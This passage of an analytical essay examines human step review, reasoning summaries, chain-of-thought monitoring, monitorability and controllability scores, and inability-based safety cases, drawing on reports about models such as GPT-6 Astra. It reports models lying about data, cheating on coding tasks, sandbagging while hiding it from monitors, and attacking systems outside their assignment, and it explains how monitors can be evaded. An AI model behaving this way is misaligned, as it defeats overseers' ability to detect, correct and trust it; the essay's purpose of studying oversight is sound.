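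**Feedback on single steps** was the basis of Ought's process supervision. A developer with a log can still mark individual lines of reasoning as good or bad and train the next model on those marks. But the developer has to decide where each step in a long chain of thought begins and ends, whereas Ought's subtasks had defined inputs and results. OpenAI also gave a reason not to train on such marks when it launched o1. It said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users, because it wanted the model to express its reasoning unaltered in case the company later chose to monitor that reasoning.

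The crossword experiment shows why rejected candidates are worth seeing. The program abandoned a branch whenever GPT-4 judged that one of the remaining clues was impossible to fill. Small crosswords contain rare and obsolete words, and GPT-4 mistook "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling. Abandoning branches helped overall, but with that rule off, the search found correct solutions to three games it couldn't solve with the rule on, though it submitted a correct solution in only one game. A reviewer with a dictionary could have checked the discarded branches and restored one that GPT-4 had wrongly rejected.

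Tree of Thoughts had to store every candidate and its ratings to work. A reasoning model may write down only some of the options it rejects, in no fixed format. The Leeds assistant rejected a morning train because it cost £120. An organiser who would have paid the extra £20 will learn about that train only if the assistant mentions it in the answer or the organiser finds it in the log.

A log is best at restoring **the record**, which lets people investigate a failure, compare thousands of runs, or check whether a model that behaved well last month still reasons in the same way. Karnofsky's plan to automate a step only after people had watched it work depends on this kind of evidence. All of these uses require access to the log, but the reader doesn't have to be present during the run.

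### Raw reasoning, a summary, or nothing

Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as R1 can read everything it writes, but the developer's blog post *what is reasoning* (2026) notes that the reasoning traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing. It also notes that companies usually hide the traces of their commercial models from users.

Even the raw text may be hard to follow. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" while deciding to lie about scientific data. The essay found that later OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2, were progressively more legible. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-6 Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. The institute's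 testers could still generally understand the text.

When OpenAI launched o1, it chose to show users a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. These reasons are connected, because reasoning that OpenAI leaves untrained for monitoring may contain things the company doesn't want users to read. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. As a developer who builds on these models, he was unhappy with the decision.

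A summary gives a reviewer less information than a log does. If the summary of the Leeds search doesn't mention the morning train, the organiser can't tell whether the assistant never considered it or the summary left it out. Yudkowsky's problem of the short report applies here too, but the report now describes the search as well as the plan. A reviewer also can't reliably mark a single step as wrong, because one sentence of the summary may cover several pages of reasoning.

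Sometimes a reviewer doesn't even get a summary. When UK AISI tested Astra through OpenAI's user-facing interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber runs. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports this finding and says that the same problem in deployment could undermine monitoring that relies on summaries. UK AISI intends to use such monitoring during its cyber evaluations. The 80% is the highest rate the testers saw, not an average, but it occurred on long runs, where a reviewer has the most to keep track of.

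OpenAI says its internal monitoring covers Astra's full runs, including the chain of thought. So the developer may have a nearly complete record of a run while an outside tester has a fifth of the summaries. Anyone who argues that a system is safer because its reasoning can be reviewed should therefore say who can review it, since an arrangement that satisfies the company's safety team may leave a customer or a government with nothing to review.

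### How well people reviewed steps when they could

These losses matter only to the extent that reviewers were catching problems. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. One group watched the assistant do everything. The second could edit the plan before it ran, the third could approve, correct or override each action, and the fourth could do both. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws.

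For each flawed plan, between 79% and 97% of the people who could not edit it said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the assistant paid the credit card bill correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs despite a flaw in the plan. The plan for two currency exchanges is better evidence of poor review. It put both exchanges into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so every run with the unedited plan failed. In each group that saw this plan but could not edit it, at least 80% of people trusted it, even though the tutorial had explained the one-action rule. Among people who could edit the plan, the success rate was still only 10% to 13%.

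Editing also made the three correct plans worse, lowering their scores on a five-point scale from 5.0 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm-setting task, the assistant succeeded 95% of the time when people left everything to it and 75% of the time when they edited the plan and then let it run. Across all six tasks, success averaged 54% with no involvement and 56% with involvement at both stages, and neither kind of involvement improved it consistently. Most people did use the controls; 104 of the 121 who could edit plans changed at least one.

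Checking clearly helped in one task, planning a trip to Japan. The assistant had a correct plan but often selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could check each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. They could compare a specific choice with a written request. A reasoning model could select the itinerary partway through a response and build the rest of the trip around it before the user saw the choice.

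The participants had nothing at stake except a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. Professionals working on their own projects might review more carefully. The largest body of recent evidence about them comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the agent by default asked for approval before it ran a command or modified a file, and that over time people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

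Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe. So the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

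Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose. But behaviour outside the study supports the same conclusion. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

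Users treat plans differently from single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans are closer to what advocates of step review had in mind, but they come up much less often. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad ones users approved. The rejection rate shows that people are reading the plans, which we can't say of many commands, but it doesn't show how often they catch a dangerous plan.

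### Three checks or one

The number of checks can greatly affect how many bad plans a reviewer misses. Suppose a system produces 1,000 bad plans, and a reviewer sees each plan at three stages and catches half of the bad ones at each stage. If the checks are independent, 500 bad plans get past the first, 250 past the second and 125, or 12.5%, past the third. If the search moves inside one response, only the final check remains, and a reviewer who is no better at it than before misses 500 bad plans, or 50%.

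The final reviewer sees the whole plan, which may help. But to match the three independent checks, they would have to catch 87.5% of the bad plans instead of half.

The three checks are unlikely to be independent, because the same person often does all of them, with the same gaps in their knowledge, and each stage may repeat the false premise of the one before. Suppose this reviewer cannot detect 250 of the 1,000 bad plans at any stage. Each check on its own must then catch two-thirds of the other 750 to catch half of all the bad plans. If the checks are independent for those 750, about 28 of them get past all three, so the reviewer misses about 278 in total, or 27.8%. If the checks always succeed or fail together, the reviewer misses 50% with three checks, the same as with one.

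Three checks are also no better than one at catching a flaw that first appears at the last stage. If the assistant has the right day and a sensible shortlist but then picks a hotel on the wrong side of the city, neither earlier review could have caught the mistake.

The catch rate may fall as the number of checks rises, as it did for Anthropic's testers. If a reviewer who has already answered 50 requests catches 5% of the dangerous ones, three independent checks at that rate catch about 14%, which is less than the 17% a single check catches at the early-session rate. These rates are for commands and may not carry over to plans, but they show how large the effect could be.

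## Can monitoring the written chain of thought replace step review?

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning along with other information about the run and flags anything suspicious. It doesn't tire, and it can read everything the model writes. It can replace a human reviewer only if the reasoning that matters is in the text and the monitor recognises it.

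### Why dangerous reasoning might appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect models to write out their reasoning. Models can't finish some tasks without doing so, and on others they tend to do it anyway.

The argument from need concerns the harms people fear most, such as a model copying its own weights off a developer's servers without anyone noticing. To do this, the model would have to plan several moves ahead and anticipate how people would respond. If the plan takes enough consecutive steps, a transformer has to use its text as working memory. People can by default understand that text because models learned to write from human language, so a monitor should be able to find the plan.

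Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. An agent that manages a company's databases could delete one with a single command. The argument also shows only that *some* of the reasoning must be in the text, so a model might write out the harmless part and do the incriminating part in its activations.

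A model's tendency to think out loud is a habit that training could weaken. A developer who penalises long chains of thought to save money may teach the model to leave out steps that a monitor needs. A chain of thought with no trace of sabotage is good evidence that the model didn't plan any if it would have had to write out its reasoning to sabotage the project, but weak evidence if it could have done so without writing that reasoning down.

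Models that misbehaved have often written things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". This is partly because reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, so a model can learn to keep bad intentions out of its answers without learning to keep them out of its chain of thought. Training on answers may still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how many of these admissions appeared because the model needed to write out its reasoning and how many because it tends to do so anyway.

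### Text that computes and text that rationalises

The assistant can tell the organiser of the Leeds lecture whether a £90 trip fits a £100 budget without writing out any steps, so any reasoning it does write isn't needed to reach the answer. To fit six speakers' trains and hotels into one budget, it will probably have to write out its working.

When a task is hard enough, the chain of thought is a necessary part of the computation, but on an easy task it may be a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning text that justifies an answer the model had already reached. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) relies on this distinction, which Emmons and others had developed earlier that year.

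They therefore looked only at hard questions that models had answered correctly, since a correct answer implies that the necessary reasoning happened somewhere. A language model graded each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and on coverage (whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer). Five models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage, but some of R1's chains lacked most of the calculations that the correct answer required. The scores measure how models write by default, and the paper recommends separate tests for models that are trying to hide something.

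In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) corrupted the written reasoning of a small model, Qwen 3-4B, a technique Anthropic's researchers had used in 2023. They inserted flawed steps halfway through the reasoning as the model handled safe and unsafe requests for music playlists, and tracked how closely its activations matched a pattern associated with unsafe requests. In "easy" cases the activations shifted briefly and recovered. In "hard" cases the shift lasted for many steps, which suggests that the model was building on the written reasoning. However, the method partly guarantees this result, because the researchers classed a case as hard if the flawed steps changed the model's output.

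Text can also affect an answer without describing how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses models that do better on some tasks after producing a row of dots, which give the network more forward passes but give a reader no information. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that some reasoning influenced the answer while misdescribing how the model reached it, and that other reasoning acknowledged a hint but did not influence the answer.

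A monitor can miss an influence on a model's answer even when the model needs its written reasoning to reach that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions that contained hints. Two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, gave the hinted answer to some questions only when they wrote out their reasoning, so they had probably not settled on it beforehand. Monitoring still failed to detect the hint's influence in some of these cases. Both models are far smaller than any that could carry out a sophisticated attack.

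Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three kinds of unfaithful reasoning and match each with a test:

- The model rationalises an answer it has already chosen. Researchers plant a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs the extra computation, but the words don't describe it, as with the dots. Researchers alter the text and see whether performance falls as they would expect.
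- The model hides real content in its choice of words. Researchers paraphrase the text, which keeps the apparent meaning but destroys any code, and see whether performance falls.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a single faithfulness score can be misleading.

### How OpenAI tests monitorability

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, OpenAI researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure monitorability and don't require complete faithfulness, which they consider hard or impossible to measure. They give the example of a model doing long multiplication that doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4. The written reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it.

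OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the team's suite of 13 evaluations, which cover 24 environments and fall into three types.

In an **intervention** test, something about the task is changed, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the model's answer. This requires the monitor to find out why the model did what it did, as well as noticing what it did.

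A **process** test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.

An **outcome-property** test is based on something researchers can check for themselves. In a coding task, for example, they may be able to establish whether the model cheated to get a high score. They then see whether the monitor finds evidence that the model intended to cheat.

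The researchers vary the information they give the monitor. In OpenAI's current version, every monitor gets the task inputs. A CoT-only monitor also gets the reasoning, an action-only monitor gets the tool calls, their results and the final output, and a full-context monitor gets all of these. The action-only result shows what oversight would remain without the written reasoning.

### The score

The suite reports a score called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the basic formula:

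g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags no runs also scores 0.

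Intervention tests need to adjust the monitor's true positive rate, because nobody can tell whether the hint caused a particular answer. Suppose the Leeds assistant picks the Station Hotel in 20 out of 100 runs, but in 60 out of 100 when the prompt mentions that the organiser's friend manages it. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of those 60 choices, and the other 20 might have happened without it. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, the adjusted true positive rate is 30 out of 40, or 0.75.

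*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) then multiplies the adjusted rate by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs without the hint and one for runs with the hint in which the model chose an answer other than the hinted one. If both true negative rates are 0.9, the score in this example is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the adjusted rate is an upper limit on the share of real cases that the monitor caught. If the friend accounts for exactly 40 choices, 20 of the monitor's 30 flags might have fallen on runs in which the assistant would have picked the Station Hotel anyway, leaving 10 real catches out of 40. The data are therefore compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 25% to 75%.

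Small samples can also make a hint that does nothing look effective by chance. Guan and colleagues run each intervention problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. The team then used 60% of the runs to decide whether there was an effect and the rest to calculate the score. Late in training, too few problems showed an effect for the team to report a score. The monitor had been checking for sandbagging in runs where the model was mostly making ordinary mistakes.

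An operator can't tell from a good score how many false alarms to expect. When OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour. Suppose exactly 34 runs were bad, and a monitor caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would score 0.89 but raise about 542 false alarms while catching 31 bad runs. Korbak and colleagues point out that a high rate of false alarms may be tolerable if the developer can easily have the model try again. If people had to read every flagged run, they might soon be as inattentive as the people approving commands in Claude Code.

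### Monitorability rises with the length of the reasoning

OpenAI found in 2025 that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and two large reinforcement learning runs did little to change that. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about how to please the user.

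An operator can make monitoring easier by replacing a larger model on a low reasoning setting with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model can perform nearly as well. OpenAI calls the drawback, mainly extra computation, a "monitorability tax".

Another way to get more text for the monitor is to ask the model about its answer afterwards, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Karnofsky wanted users to question a tool about its plan, whereas here a monitor reads the replies. Follow-up questions helped most when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. They helped less when the monitor saw the follow-up answers without the reasoning behind them. A customer who can ask questions but can't read the reasoning therefore benefits less from them than the developer does.

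*Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar gap when testing whether models' own values bias their answers. Every model was much harder to monitor when the monitor saw only the response to the user, because models rarely disclosed the bias there. But access to the reasoning doesn't always help. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared nudges that models picked up implicitly with explicit instructions to act on the same nudges. The monitor's detection rate was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher with explicit instructions in three settings. In the Leeds example, a monitor would probably notice an instruction to favour the friend's hotel, but could easily miss a bias towards it that never appeared in the text.

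### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable through its chain of thought than earlier models. OpenAI ran the same kinds of test on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the monitor. Averaged across the tests, Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability was lower than Sol's at most reasoning lengths, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. The full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI uses in deployment, also did worse on Astra at most lengths, but the action-only monitor did better.

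Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and frequently left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. When the two models' chains of thought are matched for length, much of the gap closes on several tests. When both models are set to medium reasoning effort, Astra writes far less than Sol and scores lower in almost every environment. The comparison at equal effort is closer to everyday use, because an operator chooses an effort setting and has to accept whatever length of reasoning results.

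The length of the reasoning doesn't explain everything. On the Patient Opinion health test, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer reasoning gave what looked like a rationale independent of that change. On coding tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary modularisation. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

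Greater openness explains only part of the improvement in action-only scores. In Patient Opinion and one other test, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often. In two others, the monitor had just made more mistakes about Sol. In another, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a violation.

Action monitoring also has limits, however well a monitor scores. OpenAI expects it to catch many highly destructive actions because those actions are incriminating in themselves. But if a model does poor work on a safety research project, its actions may look the same whether it was sandbagging or lacked the ability.

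Astra evaded monitoring more often than Sol did when OpenAI instructed it to, but it appeared unable to hide reasoning that a task required.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) sets these findings against evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, the monitor judged the runs by their chains of thought, so some of the difference may come from Astra writing less incriminating reasoning rather than behaving better. Other tests are less open to this doubt because they check what the model did. In one, Sol attacked a planted target outside its assignment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

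### Control over the reasoning

A model that can control its written reasoning could keep a plan out of it. OpenAI calls this ability CoT controllability. To measure it, OpenAI gives models ordinary test questions with an extra instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought in which the model follows the instruction.

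OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length because long ones are harder to control. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it found that GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7%, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

These percentages measure how often models follow harmless instructions, as a proxy for what a model could do if it wanted to avoid detection. They don't measure how often a model conceals anything. In one example, the researchers asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told models to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly. That shows striking control, but the question tested recall, so the model didn't need to work anything out in writing. It would be much more worrying if a model could do the same during a long calculation.

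OpenAI had earlier found low controllability reassuring. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported controllability scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models. The models often noted that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but at a length of 10,000 characters, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's.

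The earlier work also suggested that reinforcement learning reduces control. One open model's score fell more than tenfold over its training. Astra's score rose during training, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the chain of thought. It also found that control rose along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, an ability that matters for claims about limited capability.

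### What the other developers disclose

Davies and Bearman compared the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest models | Substantially lower CoT monitorability for GPT-6 Astra | Concerns about monitorability, particularly for its most powerful Mythos models | Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, but its reasoning is still legible and informative |
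| Control over reasoning | Much higher for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol | Slightly higher for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos Preview, with the best prompt | No higher for Argon than for Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal length |
| Benefit of reading the reasoning | Compares three monitor views | Compares monitoring with and without the reasoning on a sabotage test | Compares three monitor views |
| Faithfulness | Reports some tests, with worse results for Astra in some settings | Finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models | Covers it in research papers but not systematically in safety reports |

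The table suggests that more than one company faces the difficulty, though the large rise in controllability appears only in OpenAI's results. The table can't show whose models are easiest to monitor, because the companies use different tasks, definitions and scores, and mostly test their own systems in private.

### Five conditions

Davies and Bearman argue that CoT monitoring depends on a chain of five conditions, and propose that developers disclose an indicator for each:

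1. The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning. Qualified outsiders should have access to the raw text and to relevant details of the model's architecture.
2. The text is in readable human language. Developers should report a legibility score.
3. The text reflects the computation that the model performed. Developers should report a suite of faithfulness tests.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour. Developers should report how much gets past it.
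5. Reading the reasoning adds something to watching the actions. Developers should report how much better monitors do with the reasoning than without it.

When several indicators worsen together, the earliest broken condition shows where the problem began. For Astra, this is the first condition, because the model can do more without written reasoning and writes less of it. Every later condition depends on that reasoning, so each is weakened too. The fifth has also weakened because CoT monitoring got worse while action monitoring got better. Reading the reasoning still helps substantially, but less than it did with Sol.

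All three developers fully report the last indicator, but none fully reports the first four. Outsiders can't check most of the figures, because only the developer has the raw reasoning.

The framework also leaves out whether the monitor is running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cyber evaluation. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its CoT monitoring would probably have caught the activity if the monitor had been running.

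Some researchers want to strengthen the first condition as far as possible by making models write out all their computation. Nobody expects complete success, because every forward pass includes some unwritten computation. It is also unclear what a model should write when it has the answer as soon as it has read the question. If it writes an explanation anyway, a monitor may mistake a rationalisation for the cause of the answer, but an empty chain of thought, though accurate, gives the monitor nothing to read.

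Commercial pressure also works against the demand, since developers would have little reason to keep long chains of thought if a model performed better with less text. These doubts are a reason to learn to monitor activations as well. OpenAI is investigating such methods, but Korbak and colleagues judge that turning interpretability research into reliable tools for overseeing agents will take further breakthroughs.

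### What a monitor can take over

Monitoring restores the reading part of step review at a scale people couldn't match. It can also restore a veto over actions if the program waits for the monitor's approval before carrying them out. OpenAI's internal system pages people who can stop the work, which is much closer to a checkpoint than reviewing a log the next morning. However, an alert can't prevent a harmful command that has already run.

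A monitor could in principle read the reasoning as it appears and stop a bad search halfway through. It still couldn't replace a person who redirects the search, because it checks for properties that someone has specified, such as cheating or deception. It might detect that the Leeds assistant was favouring a friend's hotel, but it couldn't redirect the search to the sister's spare room, which only the organiser knows about.

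Astra's chains of thought are nearly empty, which shows that a monitor may be able to recover few of the options a model rejected. Feedback on individual steps is even harder to restore, because training a model on the monitor's verdicts could teach it to disguise its reasoning, as Lanham warned. Korbak and colleagues warn that even a developer who uses a monitor only to find and fix flawed training tasks may end up selecting, over several training runs, for models whose reasoning looks clean.

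Whether the organiser can stop reading the shortlists depends on the task and on why they were reading them. If they wanted to catch deliberate wrongdoing that takes long planning, a good monitor that can block actions is a reasonable substitute, and probably better than a tired person. On tasks the model can do with little or no written reasoning, the monitor has to rely mostly on the actions. If the organiser was reading the shortlists to contribute their own knowledge and judgment, they still need a pause to do so.

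## Do claims based on limited capability survive?

When a model writes little or no reasoning, a monitor can judge it only by its actions, and safety depends partly on how much the model can do with so little written reasoning. Developers and researchers make three claims about limited capability. The weak-components claim is that each part of a system is too simple to form a dangerous plan, so any such plan must form between the parts, where people can see it. The bounded-service claim is that the system gets a small task and a fixed allowance of time and resources. The inability claim is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Only the weak-components claim depends on where in the system the search for a plan runs, while the other two depend on measurements that go out of date.

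### Components too weak to plan

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a late-2024 essay, argues that systems built from plain language models have weak components. A model trained only to imitate human text is under little pressure to surpass human ability. Programmers can get more out of it by chaining many calls together, but each step still uses a simple model trained to produce a good next token.

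The argument runs:

1. A single component can do only a little planning.
2. A dangerous plan takes more planning than that.
3. So the planning must be spread over many components and pass between them as text. **(Needs externalized steps.)**
4. A person or monitor reads the text and stops a dangerous plan. **(Needs externalized steps.)**

The Game of 24 fitted this picture in 2023. GPT-4 usually failed on its own but usually succeeded when a program ran the search, so most of the planning passed through text that the program stored. A reasoning model does the program's work in one call. If "component" means a call, the first premise is now false, and someone who reads only the text passed between calls may see only finished plans.

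According to the essay, the problem comes from reinforcement learning meant to make models more capable. This training rewards a model for solving hard problems, and therefore for planning ahead. It may also reward text that looks like ordinary reasoning but carries extra information only the model can use.

One commenter thought this training could be safer. For a given level of capability, they preferred a weak text generator that reasons at length to a strong one that reasons internally, because more of the reasoning then happens in readable tokens. Another objected that the words are only a projection of reasoning that remains as hidden as ever. The essay's author replied that the priority was to avoid reaching a dangerous level of capability at all, so comparing systems at equal capability was the wrong place to start.

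The commenter's preference is reasonable as long as the text generator stays weak. It also suggests a way to defend the weak-components claim, by treating each forward pass as the component. The text between components is then the chain of thought, and the first premise becomes a claim about what a model can do when it writes no reasoning before its answer (no-CoT capability), which researchers can measure.

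### Bounded services and plain inability

K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources, rather than a single agent with broad goals. The Leeds assistant would be such a service if it planned one trip, stopped after ten minutes and kept nothing afterwards.

If a program outside the model enforces the ten-minute limit, moving the search inside the model doesn't remove the limit, but it can change how much planning fits into that time. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, notes that GPT-6 Astra needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach the same accuracy on OpenAI's benchmarks. If a developer had shown that Sol couldn't plan a certain attack when capped at 5,000 tokens, the developer would have to repeat the test on Astra, because the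 same cap allows it more planning.

A boundary set only by instructions is weaker still. UK AISI tested Astra on difficult cyber exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything outside Astra, so no real systems were at risk. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it could behave differently on a real network. But the contrast shows that when the boundary worked, it was because Astra obeyed it, not because Astra was unable to cross it.

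A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest claim to base one on is inability. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) gives the example of a model that cannot build a bioweapon because it knows nothing about bioweapons. Such a claim holds wherever the search runs, as long as evaluators tested the whole system with its reasoning switched on. Schulz observed that developers had mostly relied on inability claims until then, and expected that they soon could not.

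OpenAI can no longer argue that its models are safe because they are incapable of serious cyberattacks. It classifies Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can still argue from limited capability for some other harms, because Astra did not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement or its Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI adds that its tests give only a lower bound on capability, since better prompts, a different scaffold or longer runs might draw out more.

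Even a sound measurement may not apply to the next model. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done significantly better than the newer trend. If danger starts at tasks ten times as long as today's best model can complete, that margin would last about 27 months at the older rate and 16 months at the newer one.

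### A safety case in two parts

Schulz proposes a two-part argument to replace the claim that a model is simply unable to cause a catastrophe. First, the developer shows that the model cannot cause one without its chain of thought. Second, the developer shows that a monitor will detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought adds.

Schulz applies this to a model that might copy itself off the developer's servers. If a way of doing so requires written reasoning, the monitor should catch that reasoning. If it doesn't, the tests without a chain of thought should have shown that the model can't manage it.

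The argument depends on both the model's limited capability without a chain of thought (CoT) and the monitor's ability to see the reasoning the model writes. Monitoring is needed because no-CoT tests don't measure what the model can do when it is allowed to write. But monitoring doesn't protect against anything the model can do without writing, so a rise in no-CoT capability can break the argument even if the monitor works as well as before.

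A safety case based on limited capability doesn't need a complete or faithful chain of thought. Irrelevant text doesn't weaken the case, and neither does unwritten computation if the model could use it during testing and still failed the dangerous task. But a developer who shows that a model can't copy itself would still need further arguments for every other route to catastrophe.

Testers can get the capability premise wrong in both directions. They overestimate what the model can do without a chain of thought if they block its reasoning channel but let it reason in its answer. They underestimate it if they fail to draw out everything the model can do internally, or if the model deliberately underperforms.

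Deliberate underperformance has become harder to rule out. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms unprompted. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did underperform unprompted, which weakens any safety case that depends on low test scores.

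Schulz says that if a developer will rely on monitoring after release, testers should check the visibility premise by giving the model every kind of help a prompt can supply, including a description of the monitor and specific strategies for hiding its reasoning. A widely used model will probably come across such material anyway. Researchers have also found that enough reinforcement learning against a monitor can teach a model to evade it completely.

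OpenAI ran one test that supports the visibility premise for Astra. It chose mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. It then told Astra to work on them secretly during a software task and hide the answers in its code. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to everything detected the mathematics every time. The monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, which a monitor in ordinary use would not be.

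Another test gave evidence against the capability premise. OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted storage server, and in some runs also told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Astra then wrote much less. Some of the successful attacks contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. Those calls and their results may have served as intermediate steps, so the whole attack didn't have to fit into one forward pass. But a developer could not have claimed that Astra needed its chain of thought for this attack. A monitor that could see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

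### Half an hour of mathematics in one step

To measure a time horizon, evaluators collect problems, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and record which ones the model solves. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate, which usually falls as the problems take people longer. The 50% horizon is the problem length, in human time, at which the fitted success rate is 50%. In a no-CoT test, the model has to answer immediately, without first writing out its reasoning.

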